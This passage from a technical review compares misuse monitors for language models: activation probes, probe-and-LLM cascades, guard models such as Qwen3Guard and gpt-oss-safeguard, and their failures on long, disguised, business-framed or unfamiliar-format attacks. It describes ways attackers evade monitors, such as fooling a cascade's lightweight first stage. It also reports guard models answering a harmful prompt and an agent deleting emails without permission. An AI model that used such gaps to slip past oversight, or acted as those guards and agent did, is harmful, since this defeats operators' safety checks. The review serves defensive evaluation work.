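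The windowed probe cut the miss rate from 87.9% to 3.0% without training on any long prompts. This was 98% of the reduction that long training data provided, and the probe flagged about as many long harmless prompts. Averaging within the window seems to matter, because the probe that took the maximum over single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. However, a similar design flagged only 8%.

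The plain attention probe looked as good as its rivals on short prompts. It missed 10% of short attacks and flagged 0.3% of ordinary harmless prompts, while the windowed probe missed 8.6% and flagged 0.7%. The plain probe was also among the best designs on a set of public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same distribution. A developer who tested only on data similar to the training data could easily have chosen it and then missed seven out of eight long attacks.

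No classifier was best on every test. The moving-average probe, which gives each new token's score half the weight, caught more multi-turn and disguised attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The windowed probe flagged 11% of those conversations and Flash flagged 20%. The published percentages correspond to only 61 conversations, so the difference is between seven false alarms and twelve, which could easily be due to chance.

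Better pooling also did little to catch disguised attacks. The windowed probe missed 42.5% of them, about the same as the plain attention probe. The attacks used new wording, so the relevant tokens may not have scored high, and pooling cannot recover a signal that is missing from every token's score.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at ones that also take a maximum over tokens. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and 27.6% of disguised ones. The search used long prompts to score the candidates, though not to train them, which gave this probe some help with long inputs that the windowed probe did not have.

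### Setting a threshold with weighted errors

Each probe needs a threshold, and the best one depends on how much the operator minds each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues gave every error rate a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average on separate validation data:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

The researchers gave false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives (harmless questions that closely resemble attacks) a weight of 2. They wanted almost no false alarms for ordinary users but accepted occasional ones on hard negatives.

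Suppose one threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts and misses 8% of attacks. Its weighted sum, without hard negatives, is 50 × 0.5 + 5 × 8 = 65. A higher threshold that flags 0.2% and misses 10% scores 50 × 0.2 + 5 × 10 = 60. The higher threshold has the better (lower) score even though it misses more attacks, because one percentage point of false alarms adds as much to the sum as ten points of misses.

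These weights may appear to treat a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed attack, but they apply to rates, and harmless prompts are far more common than attacks. Let π be the base rate, M the harm of one miss and A the harm of one false alarm. The expected harm per prompt is:

(1 − π) × A × false positive rate + π × M × false negative rate

The weights of 50 and 5 are right if the first coefficient is ten times the second, which means M/A = (1 − π)/(10π). If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, these weights imply that a missed attack is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. If attacks are ten times rarer, it is as bad as about 10,000. An operator who knows the base rate can check whether a set of weights matches how harmful it considers each kind of error.

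The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. The change reduced the share of disguised attacks that the windowed probe missed from 70% to 42%, but increased the share of ordinary short prompts it flagged from 0.2% to 0.7%.

The weights also determined whether the probe or the language model had the lower error. With a weight of 5 for misses, the windowed probe had a weighted test error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04%. With a weight of 1, the probe's error was 0.88% and Flash's 1.32%. Flash gave the same answers both times because it returned a yes or no and had no threshold to adjust. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but under the main weights its error was 2.50%, higher than both Flash's and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

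### Sending uncertain prompts to a language model

Because the probe and Flash make different mistakes, Kramár and colleagues combined them in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears any prompt that scores below the lower threshold and flags any that scores above the upper one. Flash classifies the rest. The best combination had a lower weighted error than either alone. It sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, though an appendix gives a share nearer 3%.

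Using a probe for the prompts it is confident about and a language model for the rest can produce fewer errors than using the language model for everything. Suppose, as an invented example, that Flash screens 10,000 harmless prompts and 100 attacks, raising 25 false alarms and missing nine attacks. On the prompts where the probe is confident, Flash raises 13 of those false alarms and misses five of those attacks, while the probe raises only five false alarms and misses two attacks. If the probe handles these prompts and Flash handles the others, the totals fall to 17 false alarms and six missed attacks.

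One way to find the best thresholds is to start by sending every prompt to the language model, then gradually reassign the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring prompts to the probe. The error falls as long as the probe makes fewer mistakes on the reassigned prompts than the language model would, and starts to rise when the remaining prompts are ones the probe often misclassifies.

The evidence that the cascade is cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers drew the curves of cost against error by trying many thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best threshold look better than it is. The saving is much larger than any such effect. One cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The share of prompts sent to Flash would probably differ in live use, because the test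 contained many more attacks and borderline requests than normal traffic.

Anthropic had found a similar saving in detecting biological weapons misuse. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and compared them with separate classifiers of several sizes. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which cost about 0.6% as much to run as the main model. The moving-average probe cost about 0.1% as much as the main model and ranked between classifiers that cost 2% and 9%. These costs are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential. Using the moving-average probe as the first stage of a cascade cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

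The same moving-average design that did well in one setting flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts in Google's tests. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a cascade may be easier to attack than a single strong classifier, because an attacker only has to fool the lightweight first stage. They did not test their probes against people trying to defeat them. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

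### A million labelled passages

In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI described the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors both users' requests and what Beam does in response. Beam often works as an agent, running commands and reading the results over a long session, so the probe has to find harmful steps among many harmless ones. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation that it updates at each token, so its score for the current token also depends on what came before.

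The training data came from 52,387 sessions. About half were deployment data, a third came from an automated system in which one language model prompts another to help with a cyber goal, and the rest came from two outside suppliers. A language model divided every session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then answered a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk, with more specific questions added when it was uncertain. If the possible answers still conflicted, the chunk stayed unlabelled. This left 1,041,072 labelled chunks, 22% of them harmful.

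Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on subsets of the data ranging from ten chunks to the full set. Detection improved over the whole range, with no clear plateau. They plotted the curve on a logarithmic scale, where the step from ten chunks to 100 is as wide as the step from 100,000 to a million, so each further improvement needs much more data than the last.

A simpler probe without memory did about as well at 10,000 chunks but gained less from more data. The linear probe in Anthropic's biology cascade stopped improving much earlier. Reflection's probe had more capacity, more varied data and the harder task of finding where in a session the harm occurs.

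*Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studied spam and honesty detection with only a few examples of the target class and found that, on average, adding many negative examples worked better than keeping the two classes balanced. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) recommends adding a prompt about the monitoring task before reading the activations. The probe then needs fewer examples and generalises well, but the main model has to do extra computation.

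A detector can even be built without labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons in language models by looking at which passages activated them. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### What the 93% figure measures

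Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with Kimi K3, a general language model, which they gave a written cyber policy and asked to score each chunk. They set the thresholds so that each monitor would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. On new sessions from the same sources, the results were:

| Result on the test sessions | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
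| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions flagged at least once | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged at least once | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe found many more of the harmful chunks than Kimi K3 did, but it also flagged more harmless ones, so part of its higher recall comes from a more sensitive setting. The researchers compared the two at equal false positive rates, using a version of the AUC that counts only rates up to 10%. The probe scored 0.884 and Kimi K3 scored 0.781, which suggests that most of the probe's advantage comes from being better at telling harmful chunks from harmless ones.

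The gap nearly disappears for whole sessions. A harmful session contained about nine harmful chunks on average, and a monitor needs to flag only one of them to catch the session. Kimi K3 missed 27% of harmful chunks and 7.4% of harmful sessions. If its misses were independent, it would almost never miss all nine chunks, so the misses must be concentrated in particular sessions.

An operator who reviews sessions afterwards would gain little from the probe's better recall on chunks. That recall matters more for an override, which has to stop the harmful step and let harmless work continue. But the probe was sometimes late. Of 2,828 harmful sessions, its first flag came before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. It never flagged the other 168.

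The probes needed a label for each chunk to locate the harm. When Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with a single label per session, the score for finding harmful requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641, while the score for recognising harmful sessions rose slightly, from 0.947 to 0.958. A session label indicates that something in perhaps 19,000 tokens was harmful but not where, which is enough for judging the whole session.

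Most of the probe's false alarms on chunks occurred in harmful sessions. It flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in those sessions, but only 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks, many appeared to be harmful, so some of the false alarms may be labelling mistakes.

The probe also caught most of the successful attacks in a separate test. An automated attacker run by Gray Swan, a security testing company, had succeeded against Beam in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successes, the probe flagged all but 87 of them by the end of the response. That would reduce the success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to it. At least one attack also went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, so someone willing to keep trying might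 still succeed.

With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on every token reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when the probe shared the existing four graphics processors. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds because the system held back each token until its score arrived. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but with five processors instead of four, output per processor was about 20% lower than without the probe.

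### Synthetic sessions and real ones

Alfano and colleagues also tested how much the source of the training data matters. They trained one probe on 325,469 chunks from the synthetic sessions alone, and another on 316,228 chunks from a mixture of synthetic, deployment and supplier data. On new deployment and supplier sessions, the probe trained on the mixture scored 0.836, compared with 0.698 for the probe trained on synthetic data alone. On new synthetic sessions, it scored slightly lower, 0.930 compared with 0.937. The two training sets were almost the same size, so the improvement came mainly from the kinds of data rather than the amount.

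A developer with only synthetic data would have measured 0.937 and not known about the much lower score elsewhere. Variety within the synthetic data would not have revealed the problem either. Training on sessions with simulated computer systems and testing on sessions where the commands really ran lowered the score by only 0.012. Changing the language model that generated the sessions lowered it by at most 0.029. All these sessions came from the same automated system, and they evidently had more in common with one another than with real use.

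Even after training on the mixture, the probe was less accurate on deployment sessions than on synthetic ones. At the stricter of its two settings, chosen to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, it caught 92% of harmful synthetic sessions but 73% of harmful deployment sessions. It also flagged 1.3% of harmless deployment sessions, compared with 0.2% of harmless synthetic ones. Changing the threshold would improve either the detection rate or the false positive rate but worsen the other, so it could not bring both up to the probe's performance on synthetic sessions.

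### Where general models did better

The probe lost its lead when Alfano and colleagues tested it on single requests instead of long sessions. They used 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval, Meta's public test, and a public collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The thresholds again came from the 5% setting.

| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
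|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests flagged | 78.7% | 75.5% | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Harmless single requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| AUC up to a 10% false positive rate | 0.867 | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.09% |

On single requests, the probe caught slightly more attacks than Kimi K3 but raised about twice as many false alarms. The ratio of recall to false positive rate was about 14 for the probe and 26 for Kimi K3, so when attacks are rare, a flag from Kimi K3 would be nearly twice as likely to be right. The differences in AUC are small, and the one between the probe and Kimi K3 could be due to chance. Still, the probe did not show the clear advantage it had on long sessions.

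On the coding sessions, the probe raised 18 false alarms and Kimi K3 raised one. The comparison is uneven because the probe scored every token, in sessions of up to a million tokens, while the general models judged each session as a whole. The probe's low false-alarm rate would still be too high for automatic blocking if misuse is rare. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and the probe catches 94% of those, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. At the stricter setting, the probe flagged three of the coding sessions and caught 80% of harmful sessions in the main test. With the same rate of misuse, about 8% of its flags would be correct.

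One possible explanation for the reversal is that the probe was trained mainly on long working sessions, where earlier messages help show what a user is trying to do. A single request has no earlier messages, so the probe's memory helps little. General models were trained on a much wider range of text. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash likewise did better than the windowed probe on multi-turn and disguised attacks.

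The source of the labels probably matters too. In the main test, they came from the same procedure that had labelled the probe's training data. The probe had learned to reproduce that procedure's labels, including any consistent mistakes, while the general models had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. The probe had no such advantage on CyberSecEval, whose labels came from elsewhere. Some of its 20-point lead in finding harmful chunks may therefore reflect agreement with the labelling procedure rather than a better ability to recognise harm. A test with labels from independent security experts would show how much of the lead comes from that agreement.

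The results from Google and Reflection suggest that a probe that covers only cyber misuse still needs training examples, or a suitable way of pooling, for each form the misuse may take. The general models' results also varied. The smallest Gemini model tested, 2.5 Flash Lite, missed 55% of long attacks, far more than the windowed probe.

Specialisation also makes a probe harder to change. The Iris probe reads Beam's activations, so it would need retraining for another language model, though the company could reuse the labelled sessions. If the company changed its policy on which security work to allow, it would have to relabel the affected chunks and retrain the probe. With a general model, an operator can edit the written policy and apply the new version the same day, provided it retests the error rates.

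A general model can also save some of the computation that a probe saves by judging a conversation it has just processed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. The model has already stored its computations for that conversation, so the assessment requires only a few more tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment with Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger general classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority.

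These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't show how much misuse both missed. A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking users automatically, but Anthropic uses the classifier's assessments for additional monitoring. Since June, the assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified, and have helped it improve its other classifiers.

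## General-purpose guard models on prompts they have not seen

A company that relies on narrow classifiers has to build, test and update one for each danger. It could replace them with a guard model, a language model trained to screen prompts and responses for many kinds of harm, from fraud to self-harm. This varied training might also help the model with unfamiliar prompts. General models did better than Reflection's specialised probe on isolated cyber requests. But tests since late 2025 have found that guard models often do much worse on new prompts, rules and formats, although the best-known figures exaggerate the drop in performance for some models.

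### Learning a policy from examples or reading it

To train a guard model, developers write a list of harm categories, collect prompts and responses, and label each one as harmless or assign it a category. They then fine-tune a language model on the labeled examples. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 13 categories and 56,653 examples. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are freely available models of this kind.

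OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier trained on labelled examples is traditionally not given the policy behind the labels and has to infer it from what the flagged examples have in common. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a written policy along with the content and reason about whether the content breaks it. As with the general models in the cyber tests, the operator can edit the policy without retraining the model.

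Extra training can make a model better at following a written policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to classify the content correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model succeeded in 46.3% of cases, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI built it from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking. These scores look low partly because one error under any policy makes the whole case count as a failure. If a model were right 86% of the time on each of five policies, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 47% of the time.

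OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reads a policy and applies it. It says a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when a harm is new or changing, when examples are scarce, or when a good explanation matters more than speed.

Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of compute. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning. For biology and self-harm, it therefore runs small, narrow classifiers with high recall first and sends only the relevant content to its internal policy-reading model. That more flexible model depends on the classifiers to find the content it should review.

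Some guard models combine the two approaches. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one whose default policy covers 27 categories and more than 80 specific risks. An operator can narrow, extend or replace this policy at run time.

### The drop from 91.0% to 33.8%

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

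One possible cause is that developers trained a guard on the public prompts or on copies of them in other collections, or used the public prompts to choose which version to release. Either practice raises the score without making the guard better at recognising new attacks.

The drop is too large to be explained by chance. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly (33.8%), with a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 42%, and even the top of that range is 49 points below the public score.

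The mix of prompts is a more serious problem for the comparison. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the 145 new ones were. A guard that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 32 points with no memorisation at all. Recall avoids this problem because it counts only the harmful prompts. Young's figures allow a close estimate of it, with a range because they don't show how many of the ten harmless prompts each guard got right:

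| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall barely changed. It flagged few prompts in either set, which made it more accurate on the public set because that set contained many more harmless prompts. Young found that every guard got substantially worse on new attacks, but this is true only of some guards, such as Qwen3Guard, whose recall fell by more than 50 points.

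Granite's small gap is also weak evidence that it is a good classifier, because it caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. Tossing a coin would also catch about 50% in both sets, with no gap. Granite caught more of the new attacks than Qwen3Guard, but Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged only 9% of harmless prompts. Comparing their recall on new prompts at the same false positive rate would show which is better.

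Some of the answers counted as Qwen3Guard's errors may be defensible. Young counted ten "boundary cases" as harmful, including a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Another supposedly harmful prompt asked for a late refund because the customer's grandmother had died. A shop might want its chatbot to refuse that request, but nothing in it should trigger a guard trained to detect violence and fraud. This is a concept shift, because the test used a different rule from the one the guard had learned. But even if half of Qwen3Guard's 96 errors were defensible, its score would rise only to 67%.

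The remaining gap could exist because the guards had already seen the public prompts or because the new prompts were harder. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as business or research, while the public ones were often blunt. Of the 28 with a business framing, the best guard caught only a quarter. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove the guards were trained on the public prompts, and that writing the new ones in-house may have favoured attacks expected to succeed.

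A better test would vary familiarity and framing separately. Researchers could write new prompts as blunt as the public ones, and rewrite the public ones in business language. If Qwen3Guard failed on the new blunt prompts, the likely cause would be that it had not seen them before. The framing would be the cause if it failed only on the rewritten prompts.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger collapse that it attributes to memorisation. It uses F1, a common score that combines precision and recall:

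F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector called protectai-v2 scored 100 out of 100 on a test that overlapped with public data. It scored 0, catching no harmful prompts, on JBB-Behaviors, which *GuardNet* treats as unseen. But JBB-Behaviors contains direct requests for harmful content, and protectai-v2 may have learned to detect attempts to override a chatbot's instructions instead. JBB-Behaviors is also part of JailbreakBench, which Young counted as public, so whether a benchmark is new depends on when developers trained the guard and what data they used.

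Young also found that two guard models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of responses and Granite in 11.1%. When a supposed journalism student asked for a sample fake news article, Granite wrote one. A probe cannot fail this way because it only returns a number. An operator can prevent the failure in a guard model by reading only the model's probabilities for the two labels.

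### Whether categories interfere with one another

A guard model that covers many harms has to apply several different rules at once. An AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission has done something unsafe even if the emails contain nothing offensive, whereas a hate speech rule concerns the content itself. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that learning such different rules in one model causes interference, where training on one category makes the model worse at another.

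To test this, they built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples from nine existing datasets, relabelled under 15 harm categories. Three language models labelled every sample. The researchers kept the label for the 20,133 samples on which all three models agreed, and human annotators decided the other 12,327. About half of the samples are harmful, and 35% of the harmful ones belong to more than one category.

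Mo and colleagues grouped the categories into five domains and trained a specialist for each. A specialist names any violations in its own domain and answers "none" for everything else, including violations that belong to another specialist. They compared these specialists with single models trained on all the categories, using F1 averaged over the categories in each domain:

| Domain | Specialist, 0.6 billion parameters | Single model, 0.6 billion | Single model, 8 billion |
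|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

On agent safety, the small specialist beat a single 8-billion-parameter model, 13 times its size, by 11 points. If lack of capacity were the only problem, the larger model should have closed most of that gap, so this is fairly good evidence of interference. But the larger model did better on non-violent misconduct and on social risks, such as hate speech and misinformation, where broad knowledge of language and society probably helps.

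The agent result may also be partly due to the format of the samples. Mo and colleagues calculate category scores only on harmful samples, and among those, a log of an agent using software tools is a strong clue that the violation concerns agent safety, whatever the agent did. Testing the specialist on both harmful and harmless logs would show how well it recognises the danger itself.

### Sending each case to a specialist

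In the complete system, RouteGuard, another language model acts as a router, sending each conversation to one or more specialists, or to none if it looks harmless. The system combines the violations that the chosen specialists report. As in a cascade, a harmful conversation that the router clears never reaches a specialist.

Mo and colleagues kept two of the nine datasets out of training to test the system on unfamiliar sources. The single models in this comparison had the same training data:

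| System | Harm detection F1, familiar sources | Category F1, familiar sources | Harm detection F1, new sources | Category F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.5 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3 | 71.8 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 90.5 | 70.4 | 66.1 | 46.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 65.6 | 44.3 |

Routing made almost no difference on familiar sources, but on new ones it did far better than a single Qwen3Guard, the model family Mo and colleagues used for both the router and the specialists. A single LlamaGuard, however, detected harm about as well as RouteGuard, so the choice of starting model can matter as much as the routing. RouteGuard's clearest advantage is in identifying the category of harm, which helps an operator that responds differently to, say, self-harm and fraud.

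The fall in harm detection F1 overstates how much worse the systems performed. F1 depends partly on precision, which falls when a smaller share of the samples is harmful. Calculated from the published accuracy and F1 figures, that share was between 15% and 24% for samples from new sources, compared with about 60% for the familiar ones. But RouteGuard's recall also fell, from above 90% to somewhere between 53% and 83%.

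Some of the benefit may come from using several models, whether or not they specialise. Mo and colleagues also trained five models on all the categories, differing only in their random starting point, and routed each case among them. With a small router, choosing two of these generalists gave slightly better results than using specialists, on one of the category scores. Specialists did better when the router had 4 billion parameters. Specialisation helps only when the router is good at recognising the domain, and a large router accounts for most of the system's computation.

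The practical case for routing is stronger when a new danger appears. Single models trained on one domain after another got worse at naming categories they had already learned. With RouteGuard, a developer can train a new specialist, leave the old ones unchanged and update the router. Updating the router still requires old data, since the update used a 20% sample from all the domains.

### Technical language in finance, medicine and law

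A broad guard can also misclassify prompts whose meaning depends on a technical term. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so a request for ways to hide large haircuts may be a request for help with fraud. Choi and colleagues built ExpGuard to detect such cases in finance, health care and law, as well as ordinary harms.

Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them. Three language models then labelled each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least two models chose the same category. This produced 19,907 specialist examples, to which they added 36,746 general ones, including real conversations with chatbots.

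On Choi and colleagues' own specialist test, ExpGuard scored an F1 of 93.3 on prompts, compared with 84.4 for WildGuard, the strongest general guard in the comparison. On responses it scored 92.7, compared with WildGuard's 77.4. When they retrained ExpGuard without the specialist examples, its score fell to 85.3 on prompts but only to 92.0 on responses. The specialist data therefore account for most of the 9-point lead on prompts and less than a point of the 15-point lead on responses.

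Specialist training did little harm to ExpGuard's scores on general benchmarks. Its average F1 was 1.5 points higher than WildGuard's on prompts and 0.3 lower on responses. It scored 1.6 points lower on XSTest, which checks whether a guard wrongly flags harmless prompts with alarming words, and 2.6 lower on WildGuard's own prompt test. General data mattered more for these benchmarks. Without the examples written by people, ExpGuard's average on prompts fell from 85.7 to 81.3.

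The specialist test may be easier than real use because its examples came from the same process as the training data. GPT-4o wrote the harmful prompts from instructions to describe a risk, while the harmless ones were Wikipedia articles turned into questions. A guard could learn to tell the two styles apart, as the probes in Wang and colleagues' experiments learned the phrasing of harmful questions. Bankers among the researchers checked the finance labels and mostly agreed with them, but nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the rest.

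### Altering the policy during training

Some guard models receive the written policy in their prompt during training, which should let an operator replace it later. But if the policy is the same in every training example, the model can ignore it and memorise which prompts get flagged. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, found evidence of this when they gave guards a financial services policy. LlamaGuard-3-8B scored an F1 of 65, while the general chat model it came from scored 81. The general model did better than the guard in four of the five pairs they compared, all except the smallest, at 1 billion parameters.

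To fix this, they vary the policy between training examples. First, they delete one to five harm categories at random and adjust the category labels to match. Second, they have Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite or add a rule so that a previously allowed prompt becomes forbidden. The same prompt then appears with different policies and different correct labels, so the model can't succeed by memorising the prompt.

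Liu and colleagues tested this on two small models. Aegis uses a policy familiar from training. The finance test uses an unfamiliar one, and Do-Not-Answer, which contains only harmful prompts, mixes familiar and new categories:

| Model and training | Aegis, F1 | Finance, F1 | Do-Not-Answer, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, no guard training | 72 | 54 | 95% |
| Llama 1B, fixed policy | 87 | 71 | 62% |
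| Llama 1B, altered policies | 87 | 83 | 78% |
| Gemma 2B, no guard training | 82 | 81 | 74% |
| Gemma 2B, fixed policy | 87 | 75 | 64% |
| Gemma 2B, altered policies | 87 | 80 | 57% |

For the Llama model, training with altered policies added 12 points on finance with no loss on the familiar test. The untrained version reached 95% recall only by flagging nearly everything. For Gemma, altered policies recovered most of what fixed-policy training had lost on finance, but did no better than the original model. Its recall on Do-Not-Answer fell to 57%, lower than with either alternative. The method helps only some models, so an operator would have to test it on the model and policy it plans to use.

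Duplicating the training examples lowered Llama's finance F1 to 67, so the larger training set does not explain its gain. Rewriting rules without deleting categories made the model flag every finance prompt. One likely reason is that the rewrites only made the policy stricter, so a changed rule always meant the prompt was forbidden.

The full method has a related gap. When Liu and colleagues deleted categories from the policy for a harmful prompt, they always left at least one that the prompt violated, so the training data never included a prompt that became acceptable because a rule was removed. Operators often need that kind of change, as Anthropic did with its biology rules. Training on loosened policies would require examples that break only one rule, each included both with and without that rule in the policy.

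### The same harm in another format

A guard that detects a harm in one kind of text can also miss it in another. A plan to leak private data, for example, may appear as a question to a chatbot or as a single command in a long log of an agent's actions. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that PolicyGuard-4B, which specializes in detecting policy violations, scored an F1 of 87.6 on a test of such violations but 7.1 on logs of agents' actions. Qwen3Guard-0.6B, trained on ordinary prompts and responses, scored 9.8 on the logs and 4.3 on the policy test.

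Pham and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, single-agent logs and logs of several agents working together. They then trained Qwen3Guard-0.6B to represent different versions of the same case in similar ways. Its average F1 on three unfamiliar formats rose by 45 points, while its average on eight standard tests fell by 0.35. Without the part of the training that matched the versions to one another, the average was about 20 points lower.

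The training also made the model's confidence more reliable. On agent logs, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 49 percentage points to 8. An operator that sends uncertain cases to a person or a larger model depends on this, because cases the guard gets wrong with high confidence won't be sent on. The logs were synthetic, however, and real agents may produce messier ones.

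### What each design needs

A single broad guard makes most sense for common harms on a service with a lot of traffic, because one model checks each message once. For categories such as hate speech, it can also outperform a specialist. It needs tens of thousands of labelled examples across all its categories, including hard negatives for each. To measure how well it works, the operator also needs prompts from its own service that the developer has never used, because a benchmark's rules may differ from the ones the operator wants to enforce.

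Specialists with a router suit an operator whose dangers need very different rules, or one that expects to add new dangers. Each specialist needs its own labelled examples, plus cases from the other domains to teach it when to answer "none". The router needs a sample from every domain. Synthetic examples can supply some of this data. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) starts from a description of the task and a few unlabelled examples. Language models then write more examples and debate whether each label is right. Small models trained on the results consistently beat general reasoning models and dedicated guards on the custom policies tested.

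The case for a policy-reading model such as gpt-oss-safeguard is strongest when examples are scarce but someone can write down the rule. Anthropic's list of nuclear risk indicators could be used directly as the policy. gpt-oss-safeguard can't replace OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images because it accepts only text.

It is still unclear how much specialised training such a model needs. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter guard trained to apply users' own policies. The guard was 13 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5.2, a general model, on the AdaptiveSafety test, although GPT-5.2 caught more of the harmful cases (94% against 82%). GPT-5.2 also had the higher F1 on another test, DynaBench. It scored 81.3 there, but 76.9 in Pham and colleagues' DynaBench tests, so leads of a few points may come from how researchers set up the test.

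An operator using a policy-reading model needs labelled test cases, even if it needs no training examples, because editing a sentence in the policy can change decisions on content the editor wasn't considering. The operator should keep a fixed set of harmful and harmless cases, rerun the model on them after every edit, and relabel any whose correct answer the edit was meant to change.

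## How far training on one kind of harm carries over to another

A developer with only a few examples of one kind of harm may have thousands of a related kind. Training on the related examples is useful only if what the classifier learns from them also applies to the harm it is meant to detect. Mo and colleagues found that categories trained together can interfere with one another. Martin and Roger found that training on related harms often helps but can make a classifier worse in two ways.

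### Training on a single token

They used Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Each training example contains a written question, a transcript and the correct answer, which is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The model reads the whole example, but only its answer affects the training, which minimises:

loss = −log P(correct answer)

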